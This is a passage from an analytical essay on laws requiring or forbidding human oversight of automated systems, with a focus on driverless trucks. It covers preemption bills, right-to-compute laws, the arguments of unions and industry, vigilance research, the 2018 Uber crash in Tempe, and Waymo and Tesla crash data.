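The 2026 federal bills would not block either state's rule, because both rules govern insurers' use of software to make coverage decisions, which happens after deployment and is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

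**Firing and discipline.** California's Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. If an employer relied "primarily" on such a system, a person would have had to review the system's output and other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements would apply even to innocuous tools.

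If the bill had become law, the House moratorium would have made it unenforceable, because the bill regulated automated decision systems by name and relied on civil penalties. The moratorium's exception for general laws wouldn't have helped much, because the bill didn't require a second reviewer when a manager fired someone without using software.

The human-review duty would have survived under both 2026 federal texts as a rule about how employers use AI. An employer that built its own system might have objected under the Great American AI Act draft, but firing a worker is not part of developing a model. The word "primarily" would have been a bigger practical problem for the duty than federal law. An employer could have claimed that software provided only one of several reasons for a dismissal, and a worker would have had trouble proving otherwise.

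Colorado's 2024 AI Act let people appeal when a high-risk system contributed to a decision against them on matters such as jobs, housing or loans. The appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal would not be in the person's best interest, such as when delay could endanger someone's life. Unlike California's insurance rule, the act let software make the decision first.

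Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. Broadband Breakfast reported EPIC's complaint that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The replacement appears to keep a right to have a human reconsider an adverse decision, but only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. That limit could excuse a company that makes many small decisions, because an hour of a reviewer's time might cost more than the amount in dispute.

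The House moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing either version. The 2026 texts would not affect the appeal because it concerns how a system is used after deployment. The original act's duties on developers would have been more vulnerable under the Great American AI Act draft, and a court could have struck down those duties while leaving the appeal in place.

### Right-to-compute laws

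States can also limit their own power to regulate, as Montana did in April 2025 when it enacted the first "right to compute" law, Senate Bill 212. The law requires any state or local government action that restricts the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This resembles *strict scrutiny*, a test that governments often fail and that American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights.

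Suppose a Montana agency required banks to have an employee review every loan application that software rejected. A bank could argue that the rule restricted its use of computers. The agency would have to show that the review was necessary and that no less restrictive rule, such as regular testing of the software, would be enough. A duty to review rejections only when the applicant asks would be easier to defend, because it costs less and applies only where someone sees a problem.

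The agency might also argue that the act doesn't apply, because the act describes the restrictions it covers as infringing rights to property and free expression. If a court read that description as a condition, the bank would first have to show that the requirement to review loans infringed one of those rights. If the court read it only as an explanation of why computing deserves protection, the strict test would apply to almost any rule about software.

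A right-to-compute law makes human-oversight requirements harder to impose but does not rule them out. It mainly constrains agencies and cities. The legislature can still pass a clear human-review statute, as it can in Florida and Texas. A right to compute in a state constitution, which New Hampshire legislators proposed in 2025, would be much stronger because it would also bind the legislature.

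As introduced, Montana's bill would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version appears to have dropped this oversight requirement. It requires a risk management policy that takes account of recognized standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An operator could include a shutdown procedure in that policy, but the act does not require one.

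This change is substantial because an inspector can test a shutdown capability by asking the operator to switch the system off. An operator could write a good policy even if nobody on staff still knew how to control the plant manually. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, promotes a similar Right to Compute Act that appears to follow Montana's final wording on this point. Legislators in other states who copy it would adopt the limits on government without the original duty to preserve human control.

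### The United Kingdom's narrower duty

Britain loosened its rules in 2025 by a different method. Its data protection law had prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorized it, or the person had explicitly consented.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that general prohibition for most personal data, so a company can now make such decisions on nearly any ordinary legal ground for using data. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health records. The company must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank therefore has more freedom to refuse a loan automatically, but the applicant can still ask for a person to review the refusal.

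The act doesn't bar anyone from restoring the stricter rule. It gives a government minister power, subject to Parliament's approval, to add safeguards by regulation and to specify what counts as "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. A minister could use that power to require more than a quick glance at a computer's recommendation, or to declare a quick glance sufficient, which would weaken the duty by exempting many decisions from these rules.

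## Three positions on forbidding the requirement

People who agree that a self-driving truck needs nobody in the cab can still disagree about whether a state should be able to require someone there. Some might want the law to forbid the requirement, as Florida's does. Others might want legislators, agencies and cities to keep the power but not use it. A third position, which comes mainly from legal academics, is to allow a requirement only with evidence that the person can do the job.

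### Forbid the requirement

The driverless-vehicle industry set out its case at a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, speaking for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, asked Congress to expressly allow Level 4 and Level 5 trucks in interstate commerce to run without a human driver on board. Representative Vince Fong's AMERICA DRIVES Act would do much the same. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026), a comment to Colorado legislators from a libertarian think tank, opposes a state requirement on similar grounds. The case for forbidding the requirement has four premises:

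- Human error causes most crashes, and software doesn't drive drunk, tired or distracted.
- Paying for a person on board removes most of the reason to automate.
- Rules that differ from state to state keep driverless trucks from crossing the country.
- A supervisor who can't prevent crashes gives the public false assurance.

If all four are true, a requirement costs a great deal and protects nobody, so the law should stop officials from imposing it.

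The Reason Foundation cites a federal estimate that human error or misbehavior is a critical factor in more than 90% of crashes. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and attributes 94% of serious crashes to human error. But a crash can have more than one critical factor. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told the same Senate hearing that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia. Humans drive in all three countries, so roads, vehicles and enforcement probably explain much of the difference.

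A bigger problem is that the estimate describes human drivers, while Colorado's bill would have required a person to monitor an automated truck. The relevant comparison is between the same truck with and without a monitor. Lobel addresses this by arguing that a trucker who overrides the software could make the road less safe, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the truck is already handling a hazard correctly. The requirement would do harm if that happened often. The crash figures that Farrah and the Reason Foundation cite can't show whether the requirement would do harm, because they mostly compare driverless robotaxis with ordinary drivers.

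On cost, Farrah cites research suggesting that autonomous trucks could cut the cost per mile by 20% on 300-mile trips and 30% on 900-mile trips. Much of that saving presumably comes from removing the driver's pay and the limits on working hours, so a requirement would eliminate much of it. The premise therefore seems right for freight, though it applies less to aviation. Jonathan Wood, a truck driver who spent 21 years in aircraft maintenance, points out in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) that airliners have had automation for decades and still need at least two pilots. Airlines evidently still find autopilots worth having, but they spread their pilots' pay over many passengers, while driver pay is, according to Wood, one of a trucking company's two largest expenses. The cost argument shows that a requirement for freight needs a substantial benefit to justify it, but doesn't show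 that it lacks one.

Smith doubts that a single national rule would bring the certainty that companies want. Smith has read many versions of preemption language over the years, found the effect unclear every time, and expects years of litigation over what states could still do. The AMERICA DRIVES Act fits this complaint, since its title and main clause don't match. Smith adds that variety among states gives companies a choice. Some prefer California for its certainty and others Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo has operated in both. This argument works well for robotaxis, which mostly stay in one city, but much less well for a truck going from Texas to Utah. Florida's waiver "notwithstanding any other law" also suggests that better drafting could avoid some of the litigation.

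The argument about false assurance is strongest in Lobel's version. Lobel argues that people routinely overestimate how well they perform and decide, and that a law making a human the final decision-maker reinforces the mistake. Lobel's best example is that aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Because the pilots remain on board, the example supports restricting when a person may steer but doesn't show that nobody needs to be there.

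Lobel would also go well beyond forbidding requirements for human oversight, by creating a duty to automate where machines do better and sometimes prohibiting human intervention. When Crootof and colleagues surveyed the law in 2023, they knew of no ban on including a human in the loop. Florida's statute doesn't impose one either.

Even if a requirement is a bad idea, it doesn't follow that the law should forbid it, because legislators could trust officials not to impose it. Lobel answers that people favor whatever is already in place, feel losses more than gains and distrust what seems artificial. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that being "a lot safer than people" would not be enough for driverless cars to win acceptance. If that is right, officials might keep requiring drivers long after the drivers had stopped being useful, and a legislature would have good reason to forbid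 the requirement in advance. But this argument depends on officials erring mainly toward caution. A legislature that hears mostly from companies could err the other way, and a statute would make that mistake harder to correct.

### Leave public bodies free to require a person

The Teamsters want a human operator requirement and local power to impose one, while Smith asks only that states and communities keep that power. Williams (2026), in *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, reported in May that labor groups tied to the union and the AFL-CIO had blocked industry-backed proposals in at least eight states that year. A Teamsters spokesperson promised to fight any dangerous bill that lacked human operator requirements and a right for local communities to set their own rules. These demands could conflict, since a town with that right might choose not to require operators.

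They argue that it is hard to prove a new system is safe, that local officials know things federal officials don't, and that jobs and public consent matter in their own right. Because any of these could someday justify requiring human oversight, they conclude that nobody should take that option away in advance.

According to Smith, it is much harder to determine an automated vehicle's safety in advance than to evaluate its performance after a crash. The best available proxy for safety is whether the company behind the vehicle is trustworthy. Vehicles also stay on the road for decades and can outlast their manufacturers, and Smith describes the two federal agencies responsible as tiny, with impossible mandates. On this view, the power to require a person is insurance against a company that turns out to be careless, because a state could put someone in its vehicles without banning them.

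Farrah's alternative is a safety case, which manufacturers would write themselves. Wood objects to letting companies with billions of dollars at stake certify their own products, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing had misled regulators about an automated flight-control system, so pilots' training materials didn't adequately describe it. This supports Wood's call for independent testing more than it supports keeping a driver in the truck, because both aircraft had pilots on board who couldn't prevent the crashes.

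Wood also reports that the automatic braking on a 2026 truck locked up with no hazard present, and worries about what would have happened if nobody had been there to respond. Farrah would probably answer that braking assistance, unlike a Level 4 system, is designed to rely on a driver. That distinction is fair, but an engineer would still want to know why the system braked.

The best reply to all these safety arguments is that if driverless vehicles are safer, every year of delay means more deaths. By Smith's count, about 100 Americans die in traffic every day. Smith responds that people are dying because the country is careless about road safety generally, and that other wealthy countries have cut their traffic deaths without robotaxis. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a country can neglect cheap ways of saving lives and also delay a new one.

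An expiry date or a scheduled review can limit the cost of a requirement. Teamsters (2025) backed a California bill requiring a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles that deliver goods directly to homes or businesses. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, state agencies would later have to recommend whether to remove, modify or keep the requirement. Their evidence would most likely come from states such as Texas and Arizona, where trucks already run commercially without drivers. If Congress forbade the requirement everywhere, researchers would lose the chance to compare states with and without it.

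Concrete examples support Smith's argument about local knowledge. Local officials give companies maps of schools and warnings about special events. Their emergency crews wake sleeping robotaxi passengers and move stuck vehicles. Officials also want to know what happens when a disaster cuts off communications and remote assistants can't reach the vehicles. A supporter of preemption could reply that officials can share this knowledge without the power to require a driver, and that little of it concerns whether a monitor prevents crashes. Both points are fair, but a company has more reason to return a city's calls if the city can restrict its vehicles.

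The union says openly that it wants to protect jobs. One of its California leaders said in 2025 that legislators have "an obligation to support workers and middle-class jobs". Teamsters (2024) said that an earlier bill on heavy trucks would preserve hundreds of thousands of trucking jobs and keep the roads safe. The true number is hard to establish, as Lobel puts California's truckers at only 60,000. Wood makes a more personal case, based on his father, who lost his work in South Carolina's textile mills after the North American Free Trade Agreement, had to retrain without a high school diploma, and ended up on disability after a heart attack.

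Farrah answers with a federally funded study which found that automated trucking would add up to 35,000 jobs a year on average, and that most scenarios involved no layoffs of existing truckers. But the forecast is a national total, so even if it is right, a 58-year-old driver in South Carolina may not get one of those jobs. Lobel takes the job losses more seriously than Farrah does but wants governments to deal with them through retraining, taxation and social welfare. An economist would probably prefer this policy, since it helps drivers without making freight more expensive. Its weakness is political, because drivers would give up a protection they could have now for a program that legislators may never fund.

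Smith's position is most distinctive on consent. Smith would "absolutely not" advise a community to ban automated vehicles, and thinks people should be "terrified" of conventional driving. But rapid change makes people feel they are losing control, and Smith compares local rules to a release valve on a boiler. Automated driving can survive a few places like Mackinac Island, the Michigan resort that keeps out cars, but a public with no way to object might eventually turn against the technology altogether.

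The industry believes experience builds trust faster than local control does. Farrah cites a survey in which 77% of people who had ridden in an automated vehicle were comfortable with companies testing such vehicles on public roads, compared with 35% of non-riders in the same cities. But people who already liked the idea were more likely to take a ride, so the gap probably overstates the effect of riding.

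A stronger reply is that a ban on local requirements can be democratic too. No member of Florida's legislature voted against the state's 2019 act. A town that requires drivers in passing trucks also imposes costs on people who have no vote there. This favors letting cities regulate local taxis while leaving freight that passes through to the states or Congress, a compromise that neither Florida nor Texas allows.

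### Require oversight only where it is shown to work

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents on software that helps governments make decisions about individuals, such as whom to jail before trial. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, so requiring them to do so lets agencies adopt flawed systems while appearing careful, and shifts the blame onto whoever reviewed the output. Green concludes that a government should rely on human oversight only after showing that it works.

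Green's example of this blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said on national television that the failure was a "horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but other people had chosen to buy a tool that was nearly always wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* likewise warns against scapegoating reviewers for failures that are often outside their control.

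Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court that let judges consult a risk score when sentencing. The court valued the score as a way to improve decisions, yet upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. These reasons conflict because a score can't improve sentences without changing any. More generally, if a tool isn't good enough to use alone, adding a person who can't correct it doesn't solve the problem.

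Instead of blanket requirements, Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software. For other uses, the role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgment the decision needs. A trustworthy system making routine decisions could run mostly on its own. If people were to share the work, the agency would have to test whether they can, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve surveillance technology.

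Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person or a machine should decide. Their complaint is that lawmakers add a person without saying what for. They call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers assume that combining the two yields the strengths of both, when it can just as easily yield a slow, biased person working with rigid software. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine jobs that the person might have:

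- correcting the system's mistakes
- taking over or stopping it in an emergency
- giving reasons for a decision
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- taking responsibility
- showing that someone has done something about the risk
- slowing the system down
- keeping a human job in existence
- helping people use the system

Each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects mistakes must be able to change the outcome, while someone who gives reasons must understand the decision but need not be able to change it. Someone whose role is to preserve a job only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues apply this to an automated truck that must have an alert human at the wheel. The law should make clear whether that person is there to correct errors, to keep a job or to take the blame after a crash.

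They suspect that professionals often present job protection as error correction. The Teamsters are a poor example, because they name both purposes. Even Reason (2023), a magazine critical of California's first truck bill, described unionized drivers as explicit about protecting jobs as well as public safety. But a bill's two purposes can still call for different rules. If the aim is to correct errors, the law needs to cover the truck's design as well as requiring a licensed person in the cab. Federal rules for automatic train controls, for example, require designers to keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator must act, and show why the system did what it did.

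One objection is that Green asks too much of the evidence. Experiments mostly measure performance in ordinary cases, and a person may be most valuable in a very rare one. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and disobeyed orders to respond, possibly preventing a nuclear war. A trial of a few hundred routine decisions would not have shown the value of having him there. This is a good reason to let a person stop a dangerous system, but a weaker reason to have someone approve every loan, because lending mistakes are common enough to measure.

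Sometimes even poor review seems better than none. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Green could reply that an agency shouldn't use a system that is wrong 44% of the time even with review, and that the reviewers made it look more acceptable than it was.

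Green and the driverless-vehicle industry both doubt that a human supervisor provides much protection. The industry concludes that the supervisor should be removed, but Green thinks the algorithm may have to be abandoned instead, and says the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". Green wrote about government decisions, so applying the argument to trucks takes some guesswork. Driving a truck involves less individual judgment than sentencing, so a well-tested system might qualify to run without a supervisor. But Green counts an algorithm as trustworthy only if its source code, training data and development are open to inspection, which is far more than a safety case that the manufacturer hands over on request.

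Requiring evidence also means deciding who must produce it. If a state had to prove that monitors work before requiring them, a new kind of truck could run unsupervised until someone finished the study. If the company had to prove that monitors don't work, the requirement could last for years. Green puts the burden on whoever wants to use the algorithm. A law could apply the same test to the state by letting an agency require a person only after it published evidence that the person could do the job. That would be a milder anti-mandate law than Florida's, whose waiver applies no matter how good the evidence for a human operator is.

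### Claims that safety data cannot settle

If a large, careful study found that a person in the cab prevents no crashes, the Teamsters would lose their safety argument, and Crootof and colleagues would say that nobody should justify the requirement as a way of correcting errors. But the job would be worth as much to the driver as before, and Smith's point about consent would still stand, since Smith already advises communities against bans. Lobel is right that job losses "should not muddle the evidence about safety", but a legislature need not ignore them once it has the evidence. Legislators often protect jobs at some cost to consumers, and voters can judge whether that cost is too high.

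Now suppose the study found that the person prevents half of all serious crashes. Lobel's worry about harmful overrides would look mistaken, and the industry would have to argue that the savings were worth the extra deaths, which few companies would want to say in public. Even then, the study wouldn't determine whether Congress or the states should write the rule. The industry's own position shows how little the politics can depend on the evidence. In a May 2026 letter, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) strongly supported the BUILD America 250 Act, even though the bill would require a person on board trucks with hazardous cargo. In that letter, the association praised the bill's plan for national performance standards and did not object to the on-board requirement.

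Two of the disputed questions are about facts: whether a person who monitors a machine prevents accidents, and whether people who review automated decisions correct the bad ones without spoiling too many good ones. The others are about who decides whether to require a person, and when. Congress, a state legislature, an agency or a city council could decide, either now for all future systems or once they know how well a particular system works.

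## Whether a person watching a machine prevents accidents

Whether a safety monitor makes an automated vehicle safer depends on how often the system fails dangerously, what share of those failures the monitor catches in time, and how often the monitor causes an accident by taking over when the system was working safely. Trained monitors seem to have prevented many collisions in early test vehicles. But people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, so a monitor who was very useful at first may be nearly useless once the system is reliable.

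### Why people miss rare failures

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move one step a second around a blank clock face. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

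A road is more interesting to watch than a clock face, which probably helps people pay attention. But Mackworth's pointer made about 24 double jumps an hour, while a good automated vehicle might go months without a dangerous failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed later research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It reported that people detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails, and that they tend to stop monitoring it properly, which researchers call *automation complacency*. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. A driving simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), found that people who trusted the automation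 more paid less attention to monitoring it.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about people who supervise industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to deal with whatever the designers couldn't automate. But operators lose manual skills they don't use, and someone who hasn't been controlling a process may not know what state it is in. They therefore have to handle the hardest situations with little recent practice. A trucker who spends five years watching a truck drive itself would be in the same position. Regular manual driving would help the trucker keep those skills, but the trucker could still have to take over without knowing what had happened on the road in the previous ten seconds.

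### How long it takes to take back control

A person monitoring a machine still needs time to act after noticing a problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from automation. It defines *takeover time* as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One large analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds. A truck going 65 miles per hour covers about 260 feet in that time.

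Mean takeover times varied widely between studies, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest probably come from situations with no urgency. Within studies, a minority of drivers usually took much longer than the rest. Heavy traffic also slowed drivers down. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one. The 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars averaged only 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were probably mostly trained test drivers who were already watching the road.

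Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over from an automated system better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when the warning comes much too early, partly because they may treat it as a false alarm.

These studies mostly concern Level 3 systems, which prompt the driver to take over. The person in the cab under Colorado's vetoed bills might have received no prompt, because a system that misinterprets the road may not detect its own error. That person would first have had to notice the danger, and the 2.72 seconds does not include the time that takes.

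The best recent evidence on unprompted takeovers comes from Level 2 cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver constantly watches the road. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They removed turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, leaving 6,206 takeovers during ordinary driving. In 2,031 of those, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They calculated the *time to collision*, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value was smaller in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took control.

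This doesn't mean the drivers made things worse, since a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking would have allowed, which suggests they were often responding to a real risk. But Wang and Zhou collected only takeovers that happened, so their data can't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't.

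### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

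| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
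| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The system had more than five seconds to avoid the pedestrian but never detected that she was crossing. Uber's designers hadn't allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object.

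Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If full automatic braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

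The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars.

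The company had reason to know that its operators were not always watching. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones and fired nine. Supervisors rarely checked the camera footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator, who had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

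Opponents of human-driver requirements can point out that Uber had an operator in the seat with a valid license and three weeks of training, and she didn't prevent this crash. Supporters can answer that she broke the rules and that someone doing the job properly would probably have saved a life. I think the supporters are right about this crash, but a law is more useful if it also works when the operator is bored.

 

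A rule that only requires a licensed person in the seat would therefore not address most of what went wrong. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. An inspector can check all of these measures much more easily than whether someone was paying attention on a particular night.

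### How many collisions monitors have prevented

Waymo has produced the most direct estimate of how well monitors prevent accidents. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo could simulate what its software would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) counts every simulated contact with another road user as one the operator prevented.

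By this count, operators prevented 27 contacts, or about 4.4 per million miles, and made two others less severe. In another 17, an operator was on board but neither prevented the contact nor made it less severe. Operators thus prevented more than half of the 46 contacts. They did about as well with the more serious ones, preventing or softening five of the seven actual or simulated contacts bad enough to set off an airbag.

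These figures may understate how well the operators did. In most of the contacts they failed to prevent, another driver rear-ended the Waymo car, and an operator can do little about that.

The estimate has weaknesses. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the results depend on its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. None of the 47 contacts in the study, which include one in a car with no operator, would have been likely to cause life-threatening injuries, so the study provides little evidence about the worst crashes. More than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact. Most of those were routine, but each gave the operator a chance to make a mistake, and a takeover can itself cause a collision. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's operators took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, though that may have been the better outcome.

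Waymo's results also show that monitoring can work when a company takes it seriously and the software still fails fairly often. The same operators might catch a smaller share of failures in Waymo's current cars, which presumably fail much less often.

### Crash rates without a driver

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

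| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo produced these figures, but outsiders can check them against the crash reports it must file with the federal government. The injury comparison raises the human rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32% of the total, that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

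A fairer objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Research by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which the Reason Foundation cited to Colorado legislators, partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. According to Waymo, the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the researchers compared its cars only with people driving recent models.

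The data cover ordinary streets in a few cities with little snow, but not freeways. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. So the figures are strong evidence that Waymo's robotaxis are safer than the average driver on those streets, but they provide little evidence about how safe an automated 40-ton truck would be on an interstate.

### Why fleets with monitors look worse

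Tesla's robotaxis in Austin offer a rough comparison, because nearly all of them carried human monitors during their first months. The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen monitored cars, and within about eight months Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the federal government, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported that two of the crashes caused minor injuries.

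Tesla didn't publish a crash rate with those reports, so the news site Electrek estimated one. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) gives the estimate as one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. That comparison is unreliable, partly because companies must report even light contact, while people don't report about 60% of crashes that only damage property. The estimate also rests on just 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, so given chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

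Tesla's monitored cars look more dangerous than Waymo's driverless ones, probably because companies put monitors in systems they don't yet trust and remove them once the systems improve. The monitored fleet would then look worse even if every monitor were excellent, so the comparison doesn't show that monitors make cars more dangerous. Electrek (2026) noted in March that Tesla's monitors, who kept a finger on a kill switch, were presumably preventing some crashes. If so, the software alone is worse than the reported rate suggests. Nobody outside Tesla knows by how much because, as Electrek had pointed out earlier, there is no public data on how often the monitors prevent a crash.

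Companies also use monitored and driverless cars for different work. Tesla's Cybercab, a newer robotaxi, crashed eight times in the two months after its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four of the crashes happened during driverless service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. Faster crashes hurt more people, so the difference in injuries doesn't show that the test drivers were at fault.

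Raw crash counts are even less useful. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported 236 crashes in July 2026 involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. Customers were supposed to be supervising those cars, so supervision sometimes fails. The count doesn't show how often, because it doesn't include the number of miles driven or the number of crashes that drivers prevented.

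To isolate the monitor's effect, a company would have to run the same software on the same roads and randomly assign monitors to some of the cars. Few companies would want to try this with an immature system, and with a mature one they would need an enormous number of miles to see any difference. Simulations like Waymo's are probably the best practical substitute.

### What remote assistants do

A car with nobody inside may still depend on people. Waymo says its cars can contact a remote assistant for more information in "certain challenging or uncommon situations".

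Unlike safety monitors, these assistants usually respond to a request, so they don't have to stay alert for a rare failure. But they can't help when the system doesn't detect a problem. Such an assistant would probably not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, because Uber's software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Waymo's safety data don't include how often its cars ask for help. In November 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, said that Cruise's cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, one assistant could in theory serve 25 to 50 cars, provided that they never needed help at the same moment. Many cars did need help at once during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

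Some companies also let people intervene more directly by remote. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports. Five cases are too few to show whether remote operators prevent crashes or cause them. But a remote driver who suddenly has to take over faces the same delay as someone in the driver's seat, plus the network delay.

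Waymo's low crash rate is evidence that its cars don't need someone watching the road all the time. But the company achieved that rate with the help of remote assistants, so it isn't evidence that the cars could do without them. A law that stopped states from requiring a driver would fit this evidence better than one that also stopped them from requiring enough assistants to answer the cars' requests.

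### When a monitor stops helping

This table uses invented figures to show how the same monitor can go from very useful to slightly harmful. In this calculation, every failure the monitor misses causes an accident.

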